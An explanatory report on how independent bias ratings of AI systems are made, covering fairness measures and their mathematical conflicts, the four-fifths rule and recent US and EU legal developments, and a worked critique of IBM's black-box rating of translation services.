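# Independent bias ratings for AI systems: how they are made and how far they can be trusted

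## What a bias rating is and who needs one

A bias rating is a grade or label for how unfairly an artificial intelligence (AI) system treated groups of people in a defined test. An outside party, the rater, runs the test and issues the grade. Ratings are mainly meant for organisations that use AI systems they did not build. Most organisations are in that position, according to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, a statement from the British technology trade association techUK.

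A retail chain might buy a tool for sorting job applications. The seller trained the tool on past hiring records that the chain will never see. The chain can submit applications and read the scores, but otherwise it has to rely on the seller's claim that the tool is fair. It might learn from an outside rating that version 4 of the tool, tested on 5,000 applications for shop-floor jobs, recommended 30% of the men and 27% of the women, and that the rater had decided beforehand to accept a gap of that size. (The figures are invented.) The chain could then compare the result with a rival tool's.

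*Towards Composable Bias Rating of AI Services* (Srivastava and Rossi, 2018) describes a start-up in the same position that buys a machine translation service and uses it to repost people's messages in other languages. If a translated message offends readers by the way it treats men and women, the start-up, which has no access to the training data, cannot easily tell whether the user wrote it that way or the translation service introduced the bias. Srivastava and Rossi, then at IBM, proposed a rating agency, independent of both seller and buyer, that would test such services with its own data.

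### Two meanings of bias

In statistics, bias is error that leans consistently in one direction, unlike random error, which averages out. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US standards agency NIST, covers both this sense and the legal one. US courts generally recognise two forms of unlawful bias. Disparate treatment means treating a person less favourably than similar people because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means applying a rule that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a group. A protected attribute is a characteristic for which the law or the rating's own rules restrict unequal treatment.

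A tool can be biased in the legal sense without being biased in the statistical sense. For example, a tool that perfectly predicts which applicants a firm's managers would have hired makes no errors when measured against that target, but if the managers favoured men, its predictions will too.

Srivastava and Rossi's definition has a similar problem. They call data biased when it fails to represent the real world. Their example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in which women make up a much smaller share of engineers than they do in reality. By that definition, a collection that matched today's workforce would be unbiased, even if discrimination had shaped that workforce. Somebody has to choose the unbiased baseline, and Srivastava and Rossi's scheme requires declaring it before the test.

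A rater also cannot simply borrow the legal test, because there isn't a single one. Schwartz and colleagues report that US regulators and courts measure unlawful bias in different ways, and that federal appeals courts disagree on whether a claimant must show that a gap matters in practice as well as being unlikely to arise by chance. Disability law adds a further complication, because a tool may score disabled applicants as well as everyone else on average and still shut out one person who could do the job with a reasonable adjustment. A good grade on group averages would not reveal that, so it cannot establish that a system is lawful.

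### Ratings, audits, certificates and declarations

An AI system's provider is the company that builds or sells it, and its deployer is the organisation that uses it on people, such as an employer or a bank. One company can be both provider and deployer, but the rater should be separate from both. These parties may exchange four kinds of document.

| Document | Who makes it | What that party examines | What the reader gets |
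|---|---|---|---|
| Bias rating | An outside rater | A model or a deployed system, in a defined test | A grade for how the system treated groups in that test |
| Bias audit | Usually an outside rater | A model, a deployed system or an organisation's procedures | Findings, with or without a grade |
| Certificate | An outside body | A system, a process, a person or an organisation | A formal statement that it meets a written standard |
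| Declaration | The provider | Its own product | The provider's assurance, backed by its own tests |

People use these terms much more loosely than the table suggests. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US civil liberties group, finds that "auditing", "evaluation" and "assurance" are used interchangeably. Some companies also certify themselves. What an assessment is called is therefore a poor guide to its independence. Bogen suggests looking at who controls which systems are examined, what questions the examiner may ask and whether the findings become public. An outside firm that works within limits set by the provider is more independent than the provider's own staff, but less so than a researcher who can test anything and publish everything.

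Readers can just as easily misread what a document covers. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, sets requirements for an organisation's AI governance, risk management and quality assurance. A provider could hold a genuine ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still sell a hiring tool that fails a bias test. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) describes India's fairness standard, which provides for rating the AI systems themselves. Certificates can also cover the rater's methods. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) discusses certifying a firm's process for carrying out bias audits, which would give customers some confidence in the auditor but no information about any particular AI system.

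### Why buyers need someone else to look

The main argument for outside ratings is that sellers know far more than buyers. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, use a distinction from management research between two kinds of hidden quality. "Credence attributes", such as fairness, show up only as trends over many observations. A rejected applicant sees only one of a hiring tool's decisions, and an employer who fills six posts a year with it sees too few to tell a pattern from luck. "Potemkin attributes", such as whether the provider tested the tool rigorously before selling it, can't be seen from outside however long anyone watches.

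A rater can uncover a credence attribute by running thousands of cases through the system and counting the outcomes, but needs inside information to uncover a Potemkin attribute. A rater with only black-box access, meaning the ability to send inputs and read outputs, can therefore report how a tool treated women in a test but cannot verify how the provider built it.

When buyers can't tell which systems are fair, providers also have less incentive to build them, since a provider that spends money on fairness has no convincing way to prove it. Cihon and colleagues argue that certification lets such a provider take credit for its work and exposes those that fall short. They cite studies of ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, which found that certified companies were more likely to have the required practices in place, and that companies with those practices had improved their environmental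 performance. These are correlations, and well-run companies may be more likely to seek certification. Environmental management also differs from fairness, for which verification methods were still being developed when Cihon and colleagues wrote.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the testing to providers. In *FactSheets*, also from IBM, Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018) propose that AI providers publish a standard document setting out a service's intended uses, performance and safety, including its fairness. They model it on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a written assurance, common in telecommunications and transport, for which the supplier runs the tests. They accept that suppliers may choose measures that flatter them, so they propose specifying each measure precisely enough for customers to repeat the test. They also warn that compulsory outside checks may stifle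 a young industry whose requirements are still unsettled.

*Fairness Score and Process Standardization* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal, 2022), which proposes a procedure for certifying fairness, notes that many organisations lack the resources or expertise to test the systems they deploy. A small employer buying off-the-shelf software, for example, will not rerun a provider's experiments. Precisely specified measures would still be valuable because outside raters need them too.

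Supporters of ratings often point to food labels. In the United States, the regulator designs the nutrition label and issues guidelines for assessing the food, and the manufacturer puts the label on the packet. Srivastava, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Advances in Automatically Rating the Trustworthiness of Text Processing Services*, cite a study in which 76% of adults read the label when buying packaged food and more than 60% of consumers used the information about sugar. They want AI labels to inform buyers in the same way, but to come from independent third parties that are neither developers nor consumers of the AI.

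In that respect a bias rating looks more like a bond rating, the letter grade an independent agency gives a company's debt. The food comparison is also weak because a hiring tool's bias depends on who applies and what the employer does with the scores, whereas the sugar in a biscuit is the same whoever eats it. Food makers also all fill in one official template. Without an agreed template, outside raters could each produce a different label for the same system.

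### The steps of a rating

A full rating goes through seven steps. Agarwal and colleagues' procedure covers most of them, and Bogen adds advice on disclosure.

1. **Define the system, its use and the groups.** The rater records the version, the decision it feeds into and the protected attributes to compare. Agarwal and colleagues admit that whoever picks the groups can manipulate the result.
2. **Choose the measure and the pass mark.** Bogen recommends fixing the acceptable range before the test, which stops anyone from moving the mark once the numbers are in.
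3. **Obtain access and data.** The provider may refuse to share its training data. In Agarwal and colleagues' procedure the rater then skips the checks on those data and notes the omission on the certificate.
4. **Test.** The rater runs the system on the test cases and compares the outcomes for each group.
5. **Grade.** The rater converts the measurements into a grade, or into a pass or fail.
6. **Publish.** Readers need the methods and assumptions as well as the grade.
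7. **Renew.** Some systems keep learning from the data they meet in use, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend periodic recertification.

Parts of this sequence now appear in law and official standards. Srivastava and Rossi proposed their agency in 2018. In 2021, New York City passed a law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* discusses. India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government body, has since issued a fairness rating standard, which *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (Agarwal, Kumar and Nene, 2025) aims to extend. The UK government published its roadmap in September 2025, and California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

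### Why a rating must name a version and a use

Some bias is inside the model, but a deployer can also turn an acceptable result into a bad one without changing the model. The first step is easy to neglect because people tend to think of bias as something inside the model.

Suppose a tool scores applicants from 0 to 100, and women's scores are slightly lower than men's on average. A supermarket sets a low cut-off to remove the weakest applications. It passes 80% of the men and 72% of the women, so the women's pass rate is nine-tenths of the men's. A bank with a similar mix of applicants sets a high cut-off to draw up a shortlist. It passes 20% of the men and 14% of the women, so the women's rate is only seven-tenths of the men's. A small difference in average scores affects this ratio much more when the cut-off is high. A rater who tested the tool only at the supermarket's cut-off therefore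 couldn't tell the bank what ratio to expect at its own.

The applicants may differ too. In their 2022 proposal, Agarwal and colleagues use the term "bias in usage" for what happens when someone applies a system to a purpose or population its designers did not have in mind. They also include cases where people misread the output, or where a system keeps learning while one group uses it far more than another. They observe that the same person may belong to the advantaged group in one setting and the disadvantaged group in another, so the groups to compare also depend on the use.

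All this limits what anyone can learn from testing a model on its own. Bogen judges that measurements of a model are often only tenuously related to its effects in practice, and she recommends assessing systems where people actually use them. That costs more, and a provider with hundreds of customers is unlikely to pay for hundreds of ratings. A workable compromise is to rate a few typical uses and print the conditions on the label: version 4, shop-floor recruitment, cut-off 50, men and women compared. A deployer that raises the cut-off or uses the tool for another kind of job then knows that it needs a new test. So does a deployer that installs version 5, since the provider may have retrained the model in between.

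## Choosing a fairness measure and a pass mark

After choosing a version, a use and the groups to compare, the rater must choose a fairness measure, and that choice can determine the verdict. In an invented test of a hiring tool, groups A and B have 200 applicants each. Group A includes 100 people who are qualified for the job, and group B includes 40. The tool selects 80 qualified and 10 unqualified people from group A, and 32 qualified and 16 unqualified people from group B. It treats the groups identically on one common measure, the share of qualified applicants selected, which is 80% for both. But it selects 45% of all applicants in group A and 24% in group B, so it favours group A by almost two to one on another common measure, the overall selection rate.

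### What a rater can count

| Measure | How to calculate it | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | People selected ÷ all applicants | 90/200 = 45% | 48/200 = 24% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | Qualified people selected ÷ all qualified people | 80/100 = 80% | 32/40 = 80% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Unqualified people selected ÷ all unqualified people | 10/100 = 10% | 16/160 = 10% |
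| Precision | Qualified people selected ÷ all people selected | 80/90 = 89% | 32/48 = 67% |

A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Group B's is 24% ÷ 45%, or 0.53.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, means equal selection rates, or an impact ratio of 1. It reflects a concern with how society shares out jobs, loans and other opportunities. A rater can check it without knowing who is qualified, which is useful when past discrimination has distorted the record of who counts as qualified. But a tool can satisfy it while serving one group badly. If this tool picked 90 people from group B at random, the selection rates would match, but only about 18 of those 90 would be qualified, and more than half of group B's qualified applicants would miss out.

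Equal opportunity means equal true positive rates. It addresses the complaint of a qualified person who was turned down and believes that equally qualified people from the other group had a better chance. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means*, also lists predictive equality, which means equal false positive rates. This matters most when selection is a burden. If a welfare office uses a tool to pick people for fraud investigation, the false positives are innocent people under suspicion. Equalised odds requires both rates to match across groups, and the hiring tool meets this requirement exactly.

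It fails predictive parity, which requires equal precision, so that a recommendation is equally likely to be right for either group. One in nine of the people recommended from group A can't do the job, compared with one in three from group B. Managers who notice this may start to discount the tool's recommendations for group B, which would hurt the 32 people who deserved them.

### Comparing people instead of groups

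All of these criteria compare group totals, which can hide opposite errors. A tool might favour women on one feature and penalise them on another, with the two effects cancelling out in the selection rates. To check for this, Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, proposes working out how much each feature contributed to each decision, then training a second model to guess people's group from those contributions alone. If the guesses beat chance, Ferrara concludes that the tool treats the groups differently. But the guesses could also beat chance when the tool applies one formula to everybody. If men in the sample have more experience, for example, experience will contribute more to their scores.

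Individual fairness starts from the old principle of treating like cases alike. Dwork and colleagues gave it a mathematical form in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012). Write M(x) for the probability that the tool selects person x, and d(x, y) for how different two people are in the respects that matter for the decision. The tool is fair if, for every pair,

|M(x) − M(y)| ≤ d(x, y).

Two applicants who differ by 0.05 on the distance measure d may have selection probabilities of 60% and 64%, but not 60% and 70%. This rule is close to the legal idea of disparate treatment. Nearly all the difficulty is in choosing d. If the rater counts a two-year career break as a large difference, a tool that turns away mothers returning to work may pass.

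Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires a tool to give an applicant the same probability of selection as it would have given if their protected attribute, and everything that follows from it, had been different. Changing "Ms" to "Mr" on a CV is therefore only a partial test, because if the applicant had been a man, he might also have had different hobbies, a different first job and no career break. The moral concern is that nobody should lose out because of their race or sex, including through its effects on the rest of their life.

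To apply counterfactual fairness, a rater needs a complete causal graph, a map of what influences what. *Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026) cites a review of 414 articles on credit scoring which found that none had applied the definition to real credit data. The paper's own, more modest method divides a gap in loan refusals into a part that runs directly from race to the decision and a part that runs through applicants' finances, such as their debt relative to income. It isolates the direct part by comparing predicted refusals for Black and other applicants after giving both groups the same distribution of financial profiles.

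In 89,465 mortgage applications from New York State in 2022, the racial gap in refusals was 7.9 percentage points. Rajamanickam attributes about 77% of it, or 6.1 points, to finances and the remaining 1.8 points to a direct effect of race. He calls the direct part a conservative lower bound on discrimination, but that depends on his assumptions. If lenders saw a relevant financial fact that is missing from the data, its effect would inflate the direct part. Even with perfect data, a rater would still have to decide whether to count the 6.1 points against a lending tool. A rater using demographic parity would count the whole gap, while one who objects only to the use of race itself would count 1.8 points.

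### Why the criteria conflict

The hiring tool has equal error rates and unequal everything else, and a little algebra explains why. Write p for the share of a group that is qualified: 50% in group A, 20% in group B. A group's selection rate is made up of its qualified and unqualified selections:

selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

With a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, the selection rate is 45% when p is 50% and 24% when p is 20%. So if a tool satisfies equalised odds and the groups differ in p, their selection rates must differ too. The only exception is a tool whose true and false positive rates are equal, which is no better than random selection.

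A second identity links the error rates to precision. In a group of N people, the tool selects p × N × TPR qualified people. Among everyone selected, the ratio of unqualified to qualified people is (1 − precision)/precision. Multiplying the two gives the number of unqualified people selected, and dividing that by all the unqualified people, (1 − p) × N, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR.

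For group A this is 1 × 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.1. For group B it is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1. The term p/(1 − p) is four times as large in group A, so for the error rates to match, the ratio of unqualified to qualified people among those selected must be four times as large in group B. That ratio is 10 to 80 in group A and 16 to 32 in group B.

Alexandra Chouldechova used this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), during a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. ProPublica had reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been classed as higher risk. The tool's provider replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova proved that when the groups' base rates (the p in the formula) differ, a tool with equal precision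 can't also have equal false positive and true positive rates. One useful exception is a tool that never selects an unqualified person. Its precision is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in every group, so it can satisfy all three conditions even if it misses some qualified people.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They set three conditions:

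- **Calibration within groups:** in each group, of the people to whom the tool gives a 70% chance of being qualified, 70% are, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for the positive class:** qualified people have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class:** unqualified people have the same average score in both groups.

A tool can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or if it predicts perfectly, giving every qualified person 100% and everyone else 0%.

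Both proofs hold regardless of why the base rates differ. Group B may have had worse schools, or the people who labelled applicants as qualified may have been prejudiced.

The provider could try to repair the tool by changing how many people it selects from group B, but each repair has a cost.

| Version of the tool | Selected from A | Selected from B | Impact ratio | TPR, A and B | FPR, A and B | Precision, A and B |
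|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 90 | 48 | 0.53 | 80%, 80% | 10%, 10% | 89%, 67% |
| Stricter cut-off for B | 90 | 27 | 0.30 | 80%, 60% | 10%, 2% | 89%, 89% |
| Enough people from B for a ratio of 0.8 | 90 | 72 | 0.80 | 80%, 100% | 10%, 20% | 89%, 56% |
| A perfect tool | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |

If the stricter cut-off keeps 24 of the qualified people in group B and only 3 of the unqualified, recommendations become equally reliable for both groups, but the tool turns away eight more qualified people from the group that was already doing worse. To reach an impact ratio of 0.8, the tool has to recommend 32 unqualified people in group B even if it finds all 40 qualified ones. A tool that never makes a mistake has a lower impact ratio than the flawed one, so an impact ratio alone can't show whether a tool is inaccurate for group B or accurately reproduces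 an existing difference.

### How far the conflict matters in practice

Raters don't need to require exact equality. If 80 people in group B were qualified instead of 40, the same error rates would give a precision of 84% for group B, against 89% for group A, and an impact ratio of 0.84. Many raters would accept all of those figures. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell et al., 2023) argues that models can often satisfy several fairness criteria at once if a small margin is allowed on each.

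The more the base rates differ, the less this helps. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which a tool that nearly meets all three conditions must either be nearly perfect or be used on groups with nearly equal base rates. In the original example, with 50% and 20% qualified, the tool would have to cut its false positive rate from 10% to below about 1.5% to bring the two precision figures within five percentage points. The impact ratio would then get worse, because it moves towards 0.40, the ratio for a perfect tool, as accuracy improves. A rater can save some effort by estimating the base rates before arguing about criteria.

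Where the difference is large, someone has to choose a measure, and the tool's use gives some guidance. Rajamanickam cites a comparison of criteria for credit scoring by Kozodoi and colleagues, who recommend equalised odds because a lender's two kinds of mistake have such different costs. For a fraud-detection tool, it seems natural to compare false accusations. A tool that decides who hears about a job runs before anyone has applied, so there is no list of qualified applicants from which to calculate error rates.

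Facebook's job advertisements are one such case. The campaign group Global Witness placed adverts in France without targeting either sex. As Napolitano recounts, women made up 93% of those who saw the adverts for preschool teachers and 6% of those who saw the ones for mechanics. Meta, Facebook's owner, argued that its system simply finds the people most interested in an advert. Meta was in effect choosing to measure how well the system predicts interest, and on that measure the result might be excellent. The Dutch human rights institute and the French equalities regulator both found the delivery of the adverts discriminatory in 2025.

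Context doesn't always settle which measure to use. In hiring, a rejected applicant has reason to care about true positive rates, an employer about precision, and a city government about who ends up with jobs. One easy safeguard against a self-serving choice is to publish four counts for each group next to the grade: qualified people selected, qualified people rejected, unqualified people selected, and unqualified people rejected. Readers can then calculate every group measure in the first table, whichever one the rater chose.

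### Where the 0.8 mark comes from

The best-known pass mark in this field is an impact ratio of 0.8, the four-fifths rule. A panel advising California's fair employment commission devised it in 1971, and the state published it the following year. According to *Adverse Impact and Test Validation*, a handbook by the testing specialist Dan Biddle, the panel chose 80% partly as a compromise between members who wanted 70% and members who wanted 90%. Some had preferred a test of statistical significance, but the officials enforcing the guidelines could not realistically have run one.

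The rule became federal in 1978, when four agencies adopted the EEOC's *Uniform guidelines on employee selection procedures* (the Guidelines). The EEOC, or Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, enforces US law against discrimination at work. Under the Guidelines, federal agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and will generally not regard a higher rate that way (EEOC, 2024).

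This threshold has exceptions. A smaller gap may still count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. If an employer selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women, the ratio of selection rates is 0.9, which passes easily, but chance would almost never produce such a gap. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are too small to be reliable, or if special recruiting has made the pool of applicants unusual. For example, an employer that used to hire 10 of 20 female applicants might advertise more widely and hire 18 of 60. The women's selection rate falls from 50% to 30%, even though the employer now hires nearly twice as many of them.

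The Guidelines apply the mark to selection rates by race, sex and ethnic group, and do not cover duties under age and disability discrimination laws. People have since used the figure for other purposes. Ferrara describes a standard practice in which an analyst picks a measure, such as selection rates or true positive rates, calculates one number and compares it with a fixed threshold such as four-fifths. He objects that this produces false alarms in small groups and misses real gaps in large ones.

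A pass mark of 0.8 also allows gaps of different sizes depending on the rates being compared. A tool that selects 98% of men and 80% of women has an impact ratio of 0.82 and passes, although it rejects women at ten times the rate of men. A tool that selects 2% of men and 1.5% of women has a ratio of 0.75 and fails, although the gap is only half a percentage point. If the true positive rates are 90% and 72%, the ratio is exactly 0.8, and the tool misses 10% of the qualified people in one group and 28% in the other. A rater who uses 0.8 as a pass mark should state how large a gap it allows at the tool's own rates.

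### Why 0.8 is not a legal safe harbour

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main US law against discrimination in employment. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps of a disparate-impact claim under this law. First, the claimant must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

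The four-fifths rule matters only at the first step, and only as evidence. An employer whose tool scores 0.53 may still win by proving that the tool predicts job performance. Because courts often prefer tests of statistical significance, an employer may also lose with a score of 0.85. The EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023), which gave guidance on hiring software, called the rule "merely a rule of thumb" and warned that the agency might not accept compliance as proof that a procedure was lawful. It also advised employers to ask software sellers which standard they had used, since an employer could be liable even if the seller had wrongly assured it that the tool was fair. The agency removed this guidance from its website in January 2025.

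The stage of hiring that the ratio describes also matters. Under the Guidelines, federal agencies usually take no action over individual stages if the whole process shows no adverse impact. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), however, the Supreme Court held that a balanced final result does not excuse an employer for a discriminatory stage. A ratio for the whole process therefore cannot replace one for the stage that uses the AI tool.

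### The federal position after the 2025 order

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end the use of disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, a 2026 note by the law firm Crowell & Moring). The EEOC then decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact, according to *The Death of Disparate Impact*, an analysis by another law firm, Epstein Becker Green.

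On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. It argued mainly that employers who face liability for unequal results alone will make decisions based on race to avoid it. The opinion cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a fire department promotion exam after white firefighters outperformed others. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself unlawful discrimination.

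The Office would keep disparate impact only to detect probable intentional discrimination. An employer would only need to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, while a claimant would have to prove that the practice itself caused the gap and that an equally effective alternative exists. Most hiring tools with any plausible link to the job would pass this test, whatever their impact ratio. The Office accepts that statistics can still help prove intentional discrimination.

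Other agencies have followed. The federal personnel office removed the Guidelines from its hiring regulations, effective 31 July 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding its interpretive guidelines, effective January 2027, as the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains, though such dates often slip. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted to stop collecting annual figures on the race and sex of large companies' workers, which investigators had used to choose their targets, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026).

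Disparate-impact liability remains in Title VII, where Congress wrote it in 1991, and the National Law Review stresses that private claimants and state agencies can still enforce it. Crowell & Moring notes that the Justice Department's opinion lacks the force of law, but expects defendants to use its arguments in court. So federal agencies are withdrawing their support for the four-fifths rule, while employers still face the kind of claim for which those agencies used it.

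The change affects what a provider can safely do about a poor rating. The 1991 Act already forbids employers to use different cut-off scores for different races or sexes, so they cannot use separate cut-offs to equalise the hiring tool's precision or raise its impact ratio. Redesigning the whole tool is more contested. In 2023 the EEOC told employers that they could generally change a tool during development to reduce its impact, and that they might be liable if they rejected a less discriminatory version. The Office of Legal Counsel now argues that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if it is meant to alter the racial balance. A rater can report an impact ratio without taking a side in this dispute, but it takes on more legal risk if it tells an American employer to keep adjusting a tool until the ratio reaches 0.8.

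### The European draft: choose, justify and record

The European Union is letting providers choose the measure and pass mark, as long as they explain their choice. Its AI Act includes duties to examine data for bias, and the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard, prEN 18283, to help providers meet them. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* describes the standard as covering concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and mitigating bias. The draft opened for public comment in October 2026.

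Napolitano gives the fullest account of the draft's contents. Providers must identify the groups at risk, starting from Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which covers disability, age, language, social origin and property as well as sex and race. For each risk, they must choose and justify a measure, and set the tolerated error before testing. They record all of this in a "bias profile" within the system's technical documentation. The burden of proving that the system is acceptable falls on the provider. The draft also acknowledges that no system can do best on every measure at once.

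For the hiring tool with groups A and B, the core of such a profile might look like this. The tolerances are invented.

| Risk | Measure | Tolerance fixed before the test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people in group B miss out | Gap in true positive rates | 5 percentage points | 0 points | Pass |
| Managers come to distrust recommendations from group B | Gap in precision | 10 percentage points | 22 points | Fail |
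| Group B gets too few interviews | Impact ratio | At least 0.8 | 0.53 | Fail |

A provider that listed only the risk to qualified applicants would have a clean profile. Fixing tolerances in advance doesn't address a risk the provider never listed. The official scope, published by the German standards body DIN in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), leaves providers considerable room to omit risks, because it includes bias that is "unwanted" by the provider and deployer according to their own specification of the system.

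An outside reader would be unlikely to spot the omission. Napolitano objects that only providers and the authorities will see the bias profile, and that most providers of high-risk systems will assess themselves. A rejected applicant has no right to know in advance which measure the provider chose or how large a gap it tolerated. Napolitano also reports that the draft requires testing of the data and the system's output, but only recommends testing of real-world outcomes. The tool could therefore stay within every tolerance in the compulsory tests even if managers interviewed nobody it recommended from group B.

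## Testing a service from outside: IBM's rating method

In 2018, Srivastava and Rossi designed a test that needs only black-box access to a service. They tried it on two commercial translation services. Anyone can check most of the arithmetic by hand.

Before the test, the rater names a protected attribute and specifies which distributions of its values count as biased. In the translation experiment, the attribute was gender, and the test counted "he", "she" and anything else. The rater treated an even split between "he" and "she" as unbiased and a split of 90% to 10% in either direction as biased.

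### Two steps and three grades

The rater first feeds the service balanced data. If the output is skewed, the service must have added the skew, so it gets the lowest grade, "biased", and the test stops.

If the output is balanced, the rater feeds in skewed data. A service that returns skewed output gets the middle grade, "data-sensitive biased", because it passes on whatever bias it receives. A service that returns balanced output gets the top grade, "unbiased compensating". Buyers of a service with the middle grade should be able to keep its output balanced by cleaning up their own data.

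Starting with balanced data saves work. A rater who began with skewed data would need a second test whatever the first one showed.

### The translation experiment

Srivastava and Rossi had each text translated from English into a middle language and back, so that they could compare English with English. Each text had two sentences, such as "She is a Florist. He is a Gardener", with occupations from a public list. They tested each combination of translator and middle language on three blocks of 20 texts: one balanced, one mostly "he" and one mostly "she". These 60 texts required 120 translations, because each was translated twice. With eight middle languages and two translators, the total was 1,920.

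| Middle language | Google | Yandex |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | Biased | Data-sensitive biased |
| Italian | Biased | Data-sensitive biased |
| Hindi | Unbiased compensating | Biased |
| Russian, Spanish, Portuguese, French, Arabic (each) | Data-sensitive biased | Data-sensitive biased |
| Worst of all eight | Biased | Biased |
| Worst without Turkish and Hindi | Biased | Data-sensitive biased |

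Turkish and Hindi use one word for both "he" and "she", so a translator has to guess the gender when translating back. Leaving out those two languages raises Yandex to the middle grade. Google stays in the bottom grade because of Italian, which has separate pronouns but often omits them. Srivastava and Rossi suspect that Google dropped some pronouns when translating into Italian and then couldn't recover them.

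They call the results preliminary. A definitive rating, they write, would need every supported language, other kinds of text, blocks of different sizes and more than one statistical test. Another problem is that their imagined start-up would offer the round trip so that users could check a translation, but the posted message would stay in the other language. A Turkish reader would see a pronoun that covers both sexes and would never see the English that comes back, which is the only place the skew would appear.

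### The rule that decides what counts as skewed

Srivastava and Rossi used a chi-squared test, which checks whether two sets of counts differ more than chance would readily explain. In the first step, they compared the service's output with the two skewed references. If the output did not differ significantly from one of them at 95% confidence, they called the service biased.

Assume 40 pronouns a block, two for each text. The mostly male reference is then 36 "he" and 4 "she". For two blocks of equal size, the test statistic is

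χ² = (a − b)² × (1/H + 1/S),

where a and b are the numbers of "he" in the two blocks, and H and S are the totals of "he" and "she" across both. A value above 3.84 is significant.

If balanced text comes back as 30 "he" and 10 "she", the statistic is 36 × (1/66 + 1/14) = 3.12, so the output does not differ significantly from the skewed reference and the service gets the lowest grade. If the text comes back as 29 and 11, the statistic is 49 × (1/65 + 1/15) = 4.02. The output then differs significantly from the reference, so the service does not get that grade, even though 29 to 11 also differs significantly from an even split (χ² = 4.27).

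The rule wrongly treats a failure to find a difference as proof of similarity, which makes a larger test more lenient. A service that turns balanced text into text with 80% "he" would produce a split of 32 to 8 in a block of 40. The test can't distinguish that from 36 to 4, so the service fails. In a block of 400 the split would be 320 to 80, which the test easily distinguishes from 360 to 40 (χ² = 15.7), so the same service passes the first step. A provider would therefore want the rater to collect as much data as possible, simply to make passing easier.

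Milder references cause the opposite error. *Assigning Bias Ratings to Services* (2019), a patent application on the same method, gives an example in which even a 60/40 split counts as biased. For 40 pronouns, that split gives a reference of 24 and 16. A service that returns exactly 20 "he" and 20 "she" does not differ significantly from this reference (χ² = 0.81), so it would get the lowest grade under the 2018 rule. The rater would need about 190 pronouns a block for a perfectly balanced service to pass.

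A better rule would compare the output directly with the balanced reference and test whether the gap exceeds a margin fixed in advance. More data would then reduce both false findings of bias and missed cases of it.

Srivastava and Rossi say they take the worst case when combining comparisons, so a match with either skewed reference is enough to fail the first step. But the second step compares the output with the balanced reference. If one match is enough there too, a service can earn the top grade by balancing only one of the two skewed blocks.

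### What earns the top grade

A perfect translator can't earn the top grade. Given 36 "he" and 4 "she", it returns 36 and 4, and the method counts this as passing on bias from the input. To get a better grade, it would have to change at least eight "he" to "she", returning a split such as 28 and 12 that the test can't distinguish from an even one.

Google's only top grade came when text was translated through Hindi, whose pronouns don't mark gender. For the input "He is a Nurse. She is a Optician", both translators returned a female nurse and a male optician after passing through Hindi, probably because they guessed gender from the occupation. A count of pronouns shows no change, since the output still has one "he" and one "she", even though both people's genders were swapped. If half the occupations on the list are stereotypically male and half stereotypically female, a translator that follows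 every stereotype can return a block with equal numbers of male and female pronouns.

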